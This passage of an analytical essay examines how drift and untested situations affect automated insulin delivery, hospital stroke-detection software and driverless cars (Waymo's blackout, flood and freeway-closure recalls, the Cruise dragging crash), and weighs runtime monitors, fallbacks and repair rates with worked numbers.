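Drift can change this sum in three ways. A known situation can become more frequent, which raises its f. A tested situation can start to turn out differently, which changes its h. Or a new kind of situation can appear, which adds a term.

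A hypothetical car has one harmful event per million miles on dry roads and five on wet roads. If 10% of its miles are wet, its overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5, or 1.4 per million miles. In a rainier city where 30% of its miles are wet, the overall rate is 2.2, even though the car is just as safe as before on each kind of road. If wet miles stay at 10% but ageing sensors double the wet-road rate, the overall rate rises from 1.4 to 1.9. If the car starts to encounter snow, the overall rate will also depend on its rate on snow, which nobody has measured.

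Engineers can still use the old tests in the rainier city, because they only need to look up the rainfall and recalculate. When sensors age, engineers have to repeat the wet-road tests. They have no old snow results to correct, and if the new situation is less obvious than snow, they may not know that their calculation is missing a term.

### How much insulin needs change

A woman with an insulin pump mostly faces the same situations, but the outcomes change. She eats the same dinner and takes the same dose, and her body responds differently than before.

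Some of this variation is routine. Ruan and colleagues (2016) followed 32 adults who used automated insulin delivery at home for 12 weeks. The standard deviation of each person's overnight insulin needs was about 31% of their average, compared with 17% for their daily total.

Illness and stages of life bring larger changes in insulin needs. The International Society for Pediatric and Adolescent Diabetes (ISPAD) and the American Diabetes Association publish figures for these changes in their treatment guidelines, and kidney specialists have long used a rule of thumb for people whose kidneys clear insulin slowly. Kidney disease becomes more common with age. The figures for illness and kidney disease are dosing advice, not direct measurements of how much insulin people need.

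| Change | Typical effect on insulin needs | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Illness with raised ketones | Extra doses of about 10–20% of the daily total, repeated every few hours | Hours |
| Puberty | From 0.7–1.0 units per kilogram a day to more than 1.2, sometimes 2 | Years |
| Pregnancy, from about week 16 | Up about 5% a week, roughly doubling by week 36 | Months |
| After birth | About a third below the level before pregnancy | Hours to days |
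| Failing kidneys | Down by a quarter, or by half in severe disease | Usually years |

Growth adds to the effect of puberty. A child who weighs 30 kilograms and needs 0.8 units of insulin per kilogram takes 24 units a day. At 50 kilograms and 1.4 units per kilogram, the same child takes 70. Illness can also reduce the need for insulin, because a child with a stomach infection may eat almost nothing.

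### How quickly the algorithms follow

All automated insulin systems adjust the dose within minutes when glucose rises or falls, and some also revise their own settings over several days. Medtronic's 780G does so every midnight, based on how much insulin the person received over the previous two to six days. Insulet's Omnipod 5 does so at each pod change, normally every three days. Tandem's Control-IQ starts from background rates and correction factors that the user or their clinic has to keep up to date.

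A revision every few days is fast enough for most of pregnancy. If a woman used 40 units of insulin a day before pregnancy and her needs rise by 2 units a week, a six-day average is only about 1 unit below her current daily needs.

Birth is much harder for the algorithm because her needs fall from about 80 units to about 26 within a day or so, while the six-day average is still near 80. Even after three days at 26, the average would be 53, twice what she needs. She may not receive the excess insulin, because the minute-by-minute adjustment would cut the dose as her glucose fell, and clinics normally plan new settings before the birth. But an algorithm that learns from the recent past starts from a wrong estimate whenever the body changes suddenly, including after an illness, when the average still includes the days of high need.

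Meal doses are a separate problem because these systems generally don't adjust the carbohydrate ratio the user set. A woman who took one unit of insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate before pregnancy may need one per 5 grams near the end, and someone has to notice and change the setting.

The best evidence that automation can handle a changing body also comes from pregnancy. Lee and colleagues (2023) assigned 124 pregnant women with type 1 diabetes either to an adaptive system from Cambridge or to their usual treatment. The women with the adaptive system kept their glucose in the tight range recommended for pregnancy 68% of the time, against 56% for the others. An insulin system can therefore keep working through drift of this size, at least when the change is gradual, doctors expect it and a clinic monitors the patient.

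The personal model that Ngabonziza and colleagues propose would help with slow changes for the same reason the adaptive algorithms do. A model fitted to the last month of pregnancy would describe the woman well until the birth but badly the day after. If pregnancy doubles the insulin a woman needs, her insulin sensitivity may also fall outside the range that Singh and colleagues assume in their lifetime safety proof.

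### Stroke software in different hospitals

Two figures describe how well a program reads scans. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag.

Viz.ai's program for detecting blocked arteries had a sensitivity of about 88% and a specificity of about 90% in the 300-scan study behind its FDA authorisation. Karamchandani and colleagues (2023) later tested it on 3,851 patients in a large hospital network and found a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 97%. It missed more than one blockage in five, up from about one in eight, but raised fewer false alarms. The fall in sensitivity is probably too large to be chance. It could reflect different patients, a different rule for which blockages count, or a version of the program with a higher threshold for raising an alert.

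Three studies of Aidoc's program for detecting bleeding show a similar spread. Ojeda and colleagues tested it at two American trauma centres, Voter and colleagues at a university hospital in Wisconsin, and Seyam and colleagues in daily use at a hospital in Basel.

| Study | Scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojeda and colleagues (2019) | 7,112 | 95% | 99% |
| Voter and colleagues (2021) | 3,605 | 92% | 98% |
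| Seyam and colleagues (2022) | 4,450 | 87% | 94% |

The program missed 5% of bleeds in the first study and 13% in the last. The hospitals, patients, scanners and probably the software versions differed, so these figures don't show that the program got worse between 2019 and 2022. The mix of cases explains at least part of the gap. In Basel, the program found only about 69% of subdural bleeds, which lie between the brain and the skull, so a hospital that sees many of them will measure a lower sensitivity with the same software. Voter and colleagues found that the program was less accurate in patients who had already had brain surgery.

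In the formula, a change in the mix of patients alters f, while a new scanner or imaging protocol can alter h. A CT scan has to be taken while injected dye fills the arteries to show a blocked one. If a hospital changes the timing, a healthy artery may look faint, and a program trained on well-timed scans may mistake it for a blocked one. A software update can change h for every kind of scan at once. To separate these effects, researchers would have to run both software versions on the same scans or scan comparable patients on both scanners, and none of these studies did either.

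### Misses that nobody reports

A woman whose pump gives too little insulin will see her glucose rise on the sensor. Stroke software gets no such signal when it misses a blockage, and the scan goes into the ordinary queue without an alert. If a radiologist finds the blockage, the team treats the patient and the finding goes into the hospital's records, but nobody sends it back to the program, whose log still shows only a scan without an alert. If the radiologist misses the blockage too, it may be discovered only when the patient gets worse, perhaps in another hospital.

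The number of alerts changes little when the program starts missing more blockages. In the earlier example of 1,000 suspected strokes, the program raised 162 alerts, 70 of them for real blockages. If its sensitivity falls to 78%, it flags 62 of the 80 blockages and raises 154 alerts. Missed blockages rise from 10 to 18, but no one would notice 8 fewer alerts, because the count varies by about 13 from chance alone. Checking every alert would not help much either, because the share that are correct falls only from 43% to 40%.

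The hospital has to follow up the patients who triggered no alert to discover the change. Measuring a sensitivity of about 88% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 160 blockages, or about 2,000 suspected strokes. A hospital that scans 1,000 such patients a year would need two years, and by then it may have a new scanner or a new version of the program. Several hospitals could finish sooner by pooling their cases, but the pooled figure would hide a problem at only one of them.

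Silent misses matter to the argument about accumulation because a maker cannot repair a problem it doesn't know about. Using the software to rule out a stroke makes this worse, because it removes the specialist whose reading would have exposed a miss.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits until it gets an answer.

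According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic signals failed at about noon. By about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation far exceeded their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that the count includes stops for ordinary traffic, so it overstates the number caused by dark signals.

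The stopped cars also delayed emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a unit on its way to a fire. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because the suspension did not move cars that were already stuck.

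Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. But the city reported that during that period, firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic there, though the car may have stopped for a reason other than dark signals. Neither account shows how much harm the cars did beyond the gridlock that the power cut would have caused anyway.

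The scale had changed. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they had worked in smaller outages. Its immediate remedy was a fleet-wide update that gives cars information about regional power outages, so that they request confirmation less often. The company also set up an internal alert for sudden jumps in requests.

### Why identical cars fail together

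Engineers call failures correlated when they share a cause and so tend to happen at the same time. A single car that waits two minutes for advice is a nuisance, but in a blackout, hundreds of cars with the same software meet the same situation and request help from the same small group of people.

Some invented numbers show how quickly this goes wrong. A fleet of 800 cars has remote staff who can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day each car asks for help once an hour, which makes about 13 requests a minute, and the staff keep up. In a blackout, each car asks after every 20 minutes of driving. If none of them had to wait, they would send 40 requests a minute, twice what the staff can answer. Cars therefore pile up in the queue until so many are waiting that those still driving send only 20 a minute. If W is the average wait in minutes,

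800 = 20 × (20 + W), so W = 20.

Each car spends as long waiting as driving, so half the fleet is stopped at any moment. With 300 cars, the same blackout would produce only 15 requests a minute and almost no waiting. The procedure would have seemed sound in a test with a few cars or during an outage in one neighbourhood.

The cars in San Francisco stopped at the same time and made each other's stops longer, because they relied on the same people to release them. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that Waymo apologised at a city hearing and also blamed the surge in remote requests for slow answers on the hotline. These problems don't show up in yearly averages, because Waymo provides tens of thousands of rides a day in California, and 1,593 long stops on one Saturday would hardly change its annual rate.

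Human drivers would also have been confused by dark signals, but they would not all have waited for the same control room. Some would have gone too early and others too late. A fleet's uniformity helps when the shared behaviour is good, since one update corrects every car, but one mistaken update, or one region wrongly marked as having no power, also affects them all.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman said regulators should respond by requiring proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. The blackout remedy would not provide that proof, because it depends on sending information to the cars, and an earthquake could damage the communications network as well as the power supply. SFMTA says such disasters are foreseeable even though they are rare, and wants emergency plans that grow with the size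 of the fleet. Before the blackout, during an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls and spent 38 minutes on Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response.

### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it into a creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, covering the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system and software dating back to March 2022.

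The sensors worked, but the software responded wrongly to their warning. It slowed the car without stopping it, perhaps because stopping in a fast lane risks a crash from behind. The flaw had been there for years, but the weather and the territory had changed. Waymo's published crash comparison covers five cities, and San Antonio is not one of them, so none of those 271 million miles tested the cars on its roads.

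The same day, Waymo changed its operating rules to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood, using weather-related controls and map changes, while it worked on a permanent fix. In the formula, this lowers f, the share of driving near floods, but doesn't change h, because a car that encounters deep water on a fast road may still drive into it.

The limits of that approach appeared a month later, on 20 May, when more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during rush hour and an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the flooding had begun before the authorities sent a flash-flood advisory, and that such alerts were only one of the inputs it used. It did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a burst water main, which would not be in any forecast. The newspaper later reported that only one car had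 to be recovered and "a handful" of others were delayed. Waymo temporarily halted service in five cities in response, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

A more cautious rule would cause problems too. In early May, another Waymo blocked traffic in Austin, apparently because of water on the road. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that, according to witnesses, human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. The car has to judge the water's depth from its surface, so any threshold for stopping will sometimes stop it at a puddle or let it enter a flood.

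### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025 (James, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*). Its cars had encountered construction zones before, but those on freeways posed a different problem, with higher speeds, closed ramps and long rows of cones.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into pre-planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway.

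Twelve of the 13 events fell on two days. If they had occurred independently at a steady rate over those 38 days, the chance of any day having five or more would have been roughly one in 1,000. This is another example of correlated failure. The cars had the same software and probably met the same closures, so the next car was likely to repeat the first car's mistake.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events until it had improved the cars' ability to identify closures. These measures did not prevent the events in May, when Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It then recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software between 16 and 29 June to recognise construction zones better, give those zones higher priority and slow the vehicles when they might be in one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

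The problem returned in November. After more Waymos entered active construction zones, California barred the company from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway driving throughout the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The new recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and was still working on a remedy. It attributed the events to unusual circumstances, which leaves open whether the June update failed or the cars entered closed lanes in a different way. Regulators were asking a similar question about Waymo's earlier recall over cars passing stopped school buses.

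### Could a system stay within fixed limits?

Waymo chose to drive on freeways and to enter San Antonio. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that in November 2025 the company also obtained permission to operate in a much larger part of California. One can therefore object that these events show the effects of expansion rather than age. A service that kept to the same streets, speeds and weather would meet fewer new situations each year, and repairs might well catch up with them.

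The freeway events support the objection. They would not have happened without freeway driving, and Waymo took its cars off the freeways when it could not correct the software quickly. The flood supports it in part, since a company can avoid cities with frequent flash floods, but a burst pipe could still flood a street. The power cut supports it least. Waymo had long operated on San Francisco's streets and its decisions did not cause the outage, although it did decide how many cars to run there.

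Keeping the cars within limits also does harm if they are safer than the people who would otherwise drive. Waymo's record suggests that they are safer on the city streets it covers, but the comparison leaves out freeways, so it cannot show that keeping the cars off freeways leads to more deaths.

A hospital can apply the same idea to stroke software by keeping the scanner settings and software version fixed, and testing any change on stored scans before adopting it. The mix of patients will still change as the population ages or a nearby hospital closes, and errors in the software will remain for as long as the version is fixed.

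A manufacturer can restrict its insulin system to certain ages or exclude pregnancy, but users still go through puberty, catch influenza and may become pregnant. Waymo can suspend a service while it works on a problem, and its passengers can travel some other way. A pregnant woman who switches off her automated insulin system still has diabetes and has to manage her rising insulin needs by hand. In the trial by Lee and colleagues, the women without the adaptive system spent more time outside the target range, so a rule against using it in people whose bodies are changing would have withheld it from women it helped.

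Changes in the user's body are therefore an unavoidable part of using an insulin system, rather than a company's choice. Much of this change is predictable, because millions of people have been through puberty and pregnancy. But a woman's own records contain nothing about her first pregnancy until it begins, so a system that learns only from her data will have no examples of pregnancy to learn from beforehand.

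## Recognising an untested situation during operation

Engineers cannot test every change in a body or on a road, but a system may still avoid harm if it detects that something is wrong. A runtime monitor is a program that watches a system in operation and warns or intervenes when behaviour leaves the expected range. Engineers cannot give it a list of situations they have not foreseen, but it can check whether signals that normally move together still do. An untested situation may break that relation before it hurts anyone.

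Suppose a woman's glucose is high and her pump records a correction dose of 2 units. At her usual 40 mg/dL per unit, her glucose should fall by 80 mg/dL over the next few hours, and by perhaps 40 in the first two. If it has fallen by only 5 after two hours, it doesn't match the dose in the pump's log. The insulin may be stuck behind a loose cartridge, or she may have eaten something or be falling ill. Each reading looks ordinary by itself, so the problem is visible only when the two are compared.

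The monitor also has to allow for normal variation. If the two-hour fall normally averages 40 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 15, engineers might set the alarm to sound when the fall is less than 10. This would cause false alarms after about 2% of corrections, or about once every two weeks for someone who takes three a day. But a blockage that held back half the insulin would still leave an average fall of 20, and the alarm would sound after only about a quarter of corrections.

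### Rules, learned detectors and physical models

The simplest monitors apply fixed safety rules. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a set that imitates commercial insulin pumps. When glucose falls below 70 mg/dL, the rules block any bolus and make the simulated patient eat, for example, 15 grams of carbohydrate. A real pump can only prompt the patient to eat. Engineers can easily check such rules, but these act only once glucose is already low, when earlier insulin may still be lowering it.

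A learned anomaly detector is trained on recorded data to recognise normal or faulty operation. It can find patterns that no engineer wrote down, but it is least reliable on data unlike its training examples, and an untested situation may produce such data.

A physical model predicts the signals and raises an alarm when they differ from the prediction. *PIA* (2026) uses this approach to detect attacks on industrial plants. Operators can trace a false alarm to the relation in the model that triggered it, and can replace a relation that no longer holds without retraining the rest. The approach is difficult to apply to people because the relations keep changing.

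In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) compared all three types on simulated patients. They injected 882 faults into the insulin algorithm for each of 20 patients, for example by freezing its glucose readings or setting its insulin output to the maximum. Their own monitor used 12 context-dependent rules. One rule forbids the algorithm to reduce insulin when glucose is above target and rising while active insulin is low and falling. The monitor learned the threshold for "low" from each patient's simulated data.

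When a monitor predicted a hazard, it replaced the algorithm's dose with a corrected one. The team gave four monitors the same correction method.

| Monitor | Hazards prevented | New hazards from false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Context rules with learned limits | 54% | 8 |
| Learned decision tree | 40% | 227 |
| Learned neural network | 39% | 177 |
| Physical model | 4% | 123 |

The physical model did badly largely because it predicted only five minutes ahead, which is too late to counteract insulin already under the skin. A model that predicted further ahead might have done much better. The context rules gave about two hours' warning on average. The learned monitors warned about 40 minutes earlier than that, but far less reliably. The decision tree raised a false alarm in 56% of the runs without a hazard on one simulator, and in almost all of them on the other.

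The learned monitors were trained on runs with injected faults. On runs without injected faults, their F1 scores fell by at least 48.9%, compared with 3.9% for the context rules. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of hazards caught.

*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023), a later system from the same laboratory, combines the approaches. Its neural networks predict glucose 30 minutes and two hours ahead, and were penalised during training for predicting changes that a body could not produce. If predicted glucose enters the danger zone, the system plans a gradual return to the target range and adjusts the insulin to follow it. In 6,545 simulated runs, it prevented 92.8% of the hazards, compared with 50.9% for rules alone and 52.7% for a purely learned version.

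KnowSafe intervened in 5.4% of the runs that contained no hazard. Each run lasted 12.5 hours, so this is about one false intervention every ten days. None of these interventions created a new hazard. Another learned method in the comparison prevented 85.4% of hazards, nearly as many as KnowSafe, but it intervened in 96.9% of the harmless runs and created new hazards in 21.3%.

These results are impressive but cover a narrow set of conditions. Both studies simulated nights without meals or exercise. The injected faults changed the algorithm's data and commands but not the pump hardware, so neither study included a loose cartridge or a pump held too high. The researchers also trained the learned parts on the same types of fault they later used to test them. A success rate of 92.8% on familiar faults is not an estimate of the success rate on faults nobody has imagined, and Zhou and colleagues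 acknowledge that methods like theirs perform worse on corner cases and other unseen data.

### Relearning the model of a person

Maity and colleagues designed their monitor to detect unknown faults. They assume that such a fault will break the physical relation between insulin, food and glucose even when the pump's log looks normal. Their method therefore needs only a record of normal operation and the form of the equations describing that relation, without any examples of faults.

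They start from a simplified version of the minimal model of glucose and insulin, with seven coefficients that describe the person. A neural network with connections that copy the equations takes a record of doses, meals and glucose, and adjusts the coefficients until the equations reproduce the record. The monitor repeats the process during use and compares the new coefficients with the originals:

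score = largest value of |new − original| / |original| − 0.01,

where "largest" refers to whichever of the seven coefficients has moved most in proportion to its size.

To measure how much the score varies when nothing is wrong, the researchers ran 12 fault-free simulations with different doses and meals. They averaged the scores from six and subtracted that average from each of the other six scores. The differences ranged from −0.0168 to 0.0328. The researchers widened this range by 0.0048 at each end, so the alarm sounds when the difference is below −0.0216 or above 0.0376. Judging from the published coefficients, the average was about 0.053, so the upper limit corresponds to a coefficient that has moved by about 10%.

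They then simulated a 20-gram meal with 7.5 units of insulin and a fault that held back part of the insulin and released it later. They tried five versions of the fault, each with and without a phantom meal.

| Insulin held back | Time until release | Score | Score with phantom meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 150 minutes | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 40% | 120 minutes | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 90 minutes | 0.36 | 0.27 |
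| 70% | 70 minutes | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 60% | 50 minutes | 0.35 | 0.58 |

All ten scores were far outside the interval, although glucose stayed above 70 mg/dL in every run, so a rule that checked only for low glucose would not have detected a problem. In the run that scored 0.58, the best-fitting coefficients implied that glucose spread through 318 decilitres of fluid in the person's body, compared with the original figure of 200. That volume does not change so much over one dinner, so something else must have gone wrong.

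The scores do not indicate how bad a blockage is, since holding back 20% of the insulin scored about the same as holding back 80%. They also appear to contain a mistake. The coefficients in the paper reproduce several of the blockage scores exactly, but only without subtracting the average of 0.053, which was subtracted for the normal runs. Without that subtraction, five of the six normal runs would also have set off the alarm. Subtracting the average lowers the blockage scores to between 0.22 and 0.53, still far above the limit, so the main result still holds. The paper also gives the constant in the score as 0.1 in one place and 0.01 in another, but the constant cancels out once the average is subtracted.

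### How many normal runs the alarm needs

Maity and colleagues set the interval with conformal prediction, a method that turns a set of normal scores into a limit with a known rate of false alarms. If normal scores come from the same source in random order, a new one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With six earlier scores, it has one chance in seven of being the highest. With n scores, the chance is

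1/(n + 1),

so it takes 19 normal runs to bring the chance down to 1 in 20, the 5% that the researchers wanted.

Their formula selects the fourth-smallest of their six scores, apparently because it halves the number of runs as though six were the total for both groups. With all 12 runs, it would select the seventh-smallest of six scores, which does not exist, so the interval has no 95% guarantee. If the alarm limit were the highest of six normal scores, a monitor that checked three meals a day could give about three false alarms a week. Widening the interval reduces this by an unknown amount.

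A more serious gap is that the paper reports no fault-free run with the meal and dose used for the blockages. All 12 fault-free runs had more insulin per gram of carbohydrate than the blockage runs. One had 28 units for a 20-gram meal, for which the woman in the earlier examples would need 2. Some of the difference in the scores could therefore come from the unfamiliar combination of meal and dose. Running the same meal and dose without a blockage would show whether it does.

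The simulated person's body also never changed. If a hard run raises a woman's insulin sensitivity by half, at least one of the two coefficients that determine it has to change by 20% or more, twice the alarm limit. The alarm would be justified, but a blocked pump would trigger the same one. She would need sugar after the run, but would need to check the cartridge if the pump were blocked. If she wrongly assumed a blockage and took more insulin after her run, she would be in greater danger.

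It is also unclear whether the alarm would come in time. Maity and colleagues do not report how many minutes of data the network needs, and if the data must include the release of the insulin, the alarm would come too late to prevent that release. In one figure, a blockage and a phantom meal together take glucose below the safety limit, but glucose did not fall below the limit in any of the ten scored runs. The experiment shows that the coefficients contain evidence of a hidden fault, but not that the network can give a warning before a dangerous low.

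### Detecting a missed meal

In their January 2026 companion paper, Ngabonziza and colleagues tested a monitor designed to detect food that the user has not announced, using data from a two-week study of stress in adults with automated insulin delivery. Of the 12 adults who finished the study, five had enough records of snacks eaten without a meal dose, with between 7 and 18 each.

For each snack, the researchers used the readings from 30 minutes before to 2 hours after as an example of unannounced food, and those from the next two and a half hours as an example of no food. They converted the readings into greyscale images that encode the relation between glucose and insulin, then trained a separate neural network for each person to tell the two apart.

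The networks were right 60% to 69% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because each person had equal numbers of images with and without food. The authors overstate the accuracy when they call it good for some patients.

Even these figures may be too high. Each snack produced between 26 and 30 images, about one for every five-minute reading, so images from the same snack probably look much alike. The researchers report a 30% split between training and test data, but not whether they kept images from the same snack together. If they split the images at random, almost every snack would have appeared in both sets, and a network could score well by recognising snacks it had already seen. If they kept each snack together, the test for the person with seven snacks would have included only about two of them. Either way, the accuracy on a new snack is very uncertain.

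The examples without food all came from the hours after a snack, when the body was still digesting it, so the networks may have learned to tell early digestion from late digestion. Their accuracy could be quite different during sleep, exercise or illness.

### Why most alarms would be false

In everyday use, periods with and without a missed meal are not equally common. A day contains 9.6 windows of two and a half hours. Suppose one contains a missed meal, and the monitor has a sensitivity and a specificity of 65%. On an average day it raises 0.65 correct alarms and 8.6 × 0.35, or about 3, false ones:

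0.65 / (0.65 + 3.01) = 18%.

About 18% of the alarms are right, and the monitor still fails to detect a third of missed meal doses. Coutant and colleagues found that children missed one meal dose on 22% of days. For a user who missed doses at that rate, about 4% of alarms would be right.

Other meal detectors do much better. Höchsmann, Weber and colleagues (2026) tested nine on the same data in *Performance of continuous glucose monitoring-based meal detection algorithms in young healthy adults*. The most sensitive found 90% of meals but raised 2.4 false alarms a day, while the most cautious found 49% and raised one false alarm every eight days. The table applies their results and the 65% example to both rates of missed meals.

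| Detector | Meals found | False alarms per day | Alarms right, one missed meal a day | Alarms right, a missed meal on 22% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-based, at 65% | 65% | 3.0 | 18% | 4% |
| Fuzzy logic | 90% | 2.42 | 27% | 8% |
| Model of glucose and insulin | 77% | 0.22 | 78% | 43% |
| Strict rule on rising glucose | 49% | 0.12 | 80% | 47% |

The comparison is rough because Höchsmann and colleagues studied healthy people, whose glucose rises less after meals than that of people with diabetes. They also left out afternoons, when participants often failed to log their snacks, and used a generous time window to match detections to meals. Both choices probably made the detectors look better than they would in daily use.

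*On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies and found a median sensitivity of 88%. In the median study, 93% of detections were right. This differs from the table because the share of correct detections depends on how many meals there are to find. In the data from Höchsmann and colleagues, 91% of the model-based detector's detections were right because people ate about three logged meals a day, all of which counted. If a woman announces most of her meals, the detector has far fewer left to find but makes the same number of false alarms, so a smaller share of its detections are right.

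Detectors also take time to recognise a meal. The nine algorithms needed 37 to 61 minutes on average, whereas Höchsmann and colleagues cite a target of under 20 minutes for artificial pancreas systems. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a study in which the detector took 40 minutes, and glucose control was worse than when users announced their meals. Waiting longer can give a detector clearer evidence, but the insulin is then delivered after much of the food has been absorbed.

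A false alarm does little harm if the system only asks whether the user has eaten. If the system gives insulin automatically, a 3-unit dose for a meal the user never ate could lower her glucose by 120 mg/dL. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* reports a trial in which, for this reason, participants and staff agreed on each dose before the pump gave it. They adjusted the recommended dose after 54.5% of correct detections, usually by very little, and reduced it only once. The share of time participants spent with high glucose was 10.8 percentage points lower than with the comparison algorithm, although the uncertainty was large.

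Asking the user questions can cause alarm fatigue, which Gaube and colleagues list among the risks of human oversight of insulin systems, along with the tendency to trust the system over physical symptoms. Someone who gets three or four questions a day and finds most of them pointless will start to dismiss them without thinking, including the one about the meal she forgot. The warnings may also fail if the sensor loses its signal or the battery runs out.

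### What to do after an alarm

An alarm helps only if there is a safe way to respond to it. A fallback is what a system does when it cannot continue normally, and the possible fallbacks differ greatly between an insulin pump, a stroke monitor and a car.

An insulin pump can pause when glucose is falling, but not for long, because ketoacidosis can develop within hours. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier safety designs that simply freeze the pump, because this interrupts treatment. False blockage alarms on Tandem's pumps also interrupted treatment.

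A less drastic fallback is to turn off the automation and return to a preset background rate, as systems commonly do when they lose the sensor signal. This works if the preset rate suits the user. If nobody has changed the rate since late pregnancy, a woman who has just given birth could get about three times the background insulin she needs, while the system has no glucose readings and cannot correct the dose.

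A fault in an insulin system does leave some time to respond. In the 2021 simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the hazard followed the fault by about three hours on average. In that time, a person who is awake can check her glucose with a finger prick, replace the tubing or eat, but at night she may sleep through the alarm.

Stroke software can only alert someone, so its fallback is the specialist who reads the scan. If the program detects that it cannot analyse a scan, perhaps because the dye arrived late, it should report this clearly. Otherwise a doctor may take the missing alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. Similarly, a clinic that receives no warnings from a heart monitor needs to know whether the patient's rhythm is normal or the monitor has stopped transmitting, for example because its base station is unplugged.

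A car can stop, and on a quiet street this is often the best choice. On a fast road, however, a stationary car may be hit from behind. Stopped Waymo cars also delayed emergency vehicles in the San Francisco power cut. Developers therefore often program the car to leave the traffic lane before it stops. The car needs working perception to do this safely, but its perception may be what has failed.

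### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. It braked but hit her too, and she ended up underneath it. The car stopped, then began to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and left her with serious injuries.

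Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car had detected a collision but misjudged it as an impact on its side. A camera on the car showed the woman's legs, and the software briefly detected them but did not keep track of her. The car therefore responded by pulling over, which makes sense after a minor side impact because it clears the lane and protects anyone inside.

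A human driver would probably have known that a person was under the car, or would at least have got out to look before moving. Cruise's software had no equivalent way to check. If the car had stayed where it was, it would not have dragged her, though the first impact would still have injured her.

The crash combined known conditions, since pedestrians get hit, drivers flee, and cars pull over after collisions. Cruise later told NHTSA that, before it changed the software, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had travelled about 5 million miles by then. At those rates, the chance of at least one such crash over that distance was between 5% and 39%, so Cruise could easily have driven that far without discovering the problem.

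Fallbacks are especially hard to test through ordinary use because they rarely operate. A fleet may drive millions of miles and pull over after a collision only a few dozen times. If it did so 50 times without hurting anyone, by the rule of three the manoeuvre could still cause an injury in up to 6% of cases. Developers can simulate many more such collisions, but the simulations will include a person under the car only if someone thinks of that case.

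## Repairing systems already in use

Cruise changed its software after the San Francisco crash, and the change also protected people around cars that had never hit anyone. A system can become safer with use because one accident can lead to a repair in every unit. Whether it does depends on how often new corner cases appear and how long each one remains before engineers fix it.

### Arrivals and removals

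If *a* new kinds of corner case appear each year and engineers remove *b* × U kinds a year, where U is the number outstanding, U settles at *a*/*b*. With *a* = 12 and *b* = 0.5, U settles at 24, where engineers remove 12 kinds a year, as many as appear. A system that starts with 100 kinds has about 70 after one year and 30 after five. A system that starts with none has about 9 after one year and 22 after five. Under the same maintenance, a system can therefore improve or get worse with age, depending on how many kinds it starts with.

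A corner case in this model lasts 1/b years on average, or two years when b is 0.5. That time includes noticing the problem, finding its cause, writing a correction, testing it and installing it everywhere. Faster installation helps little if a fault goes unnoticed for most of those two years. Operators of a larger fleet usually notice a problem sooner, but if they need five encounters to recognise it, those five will happen whatever the fleet's size.

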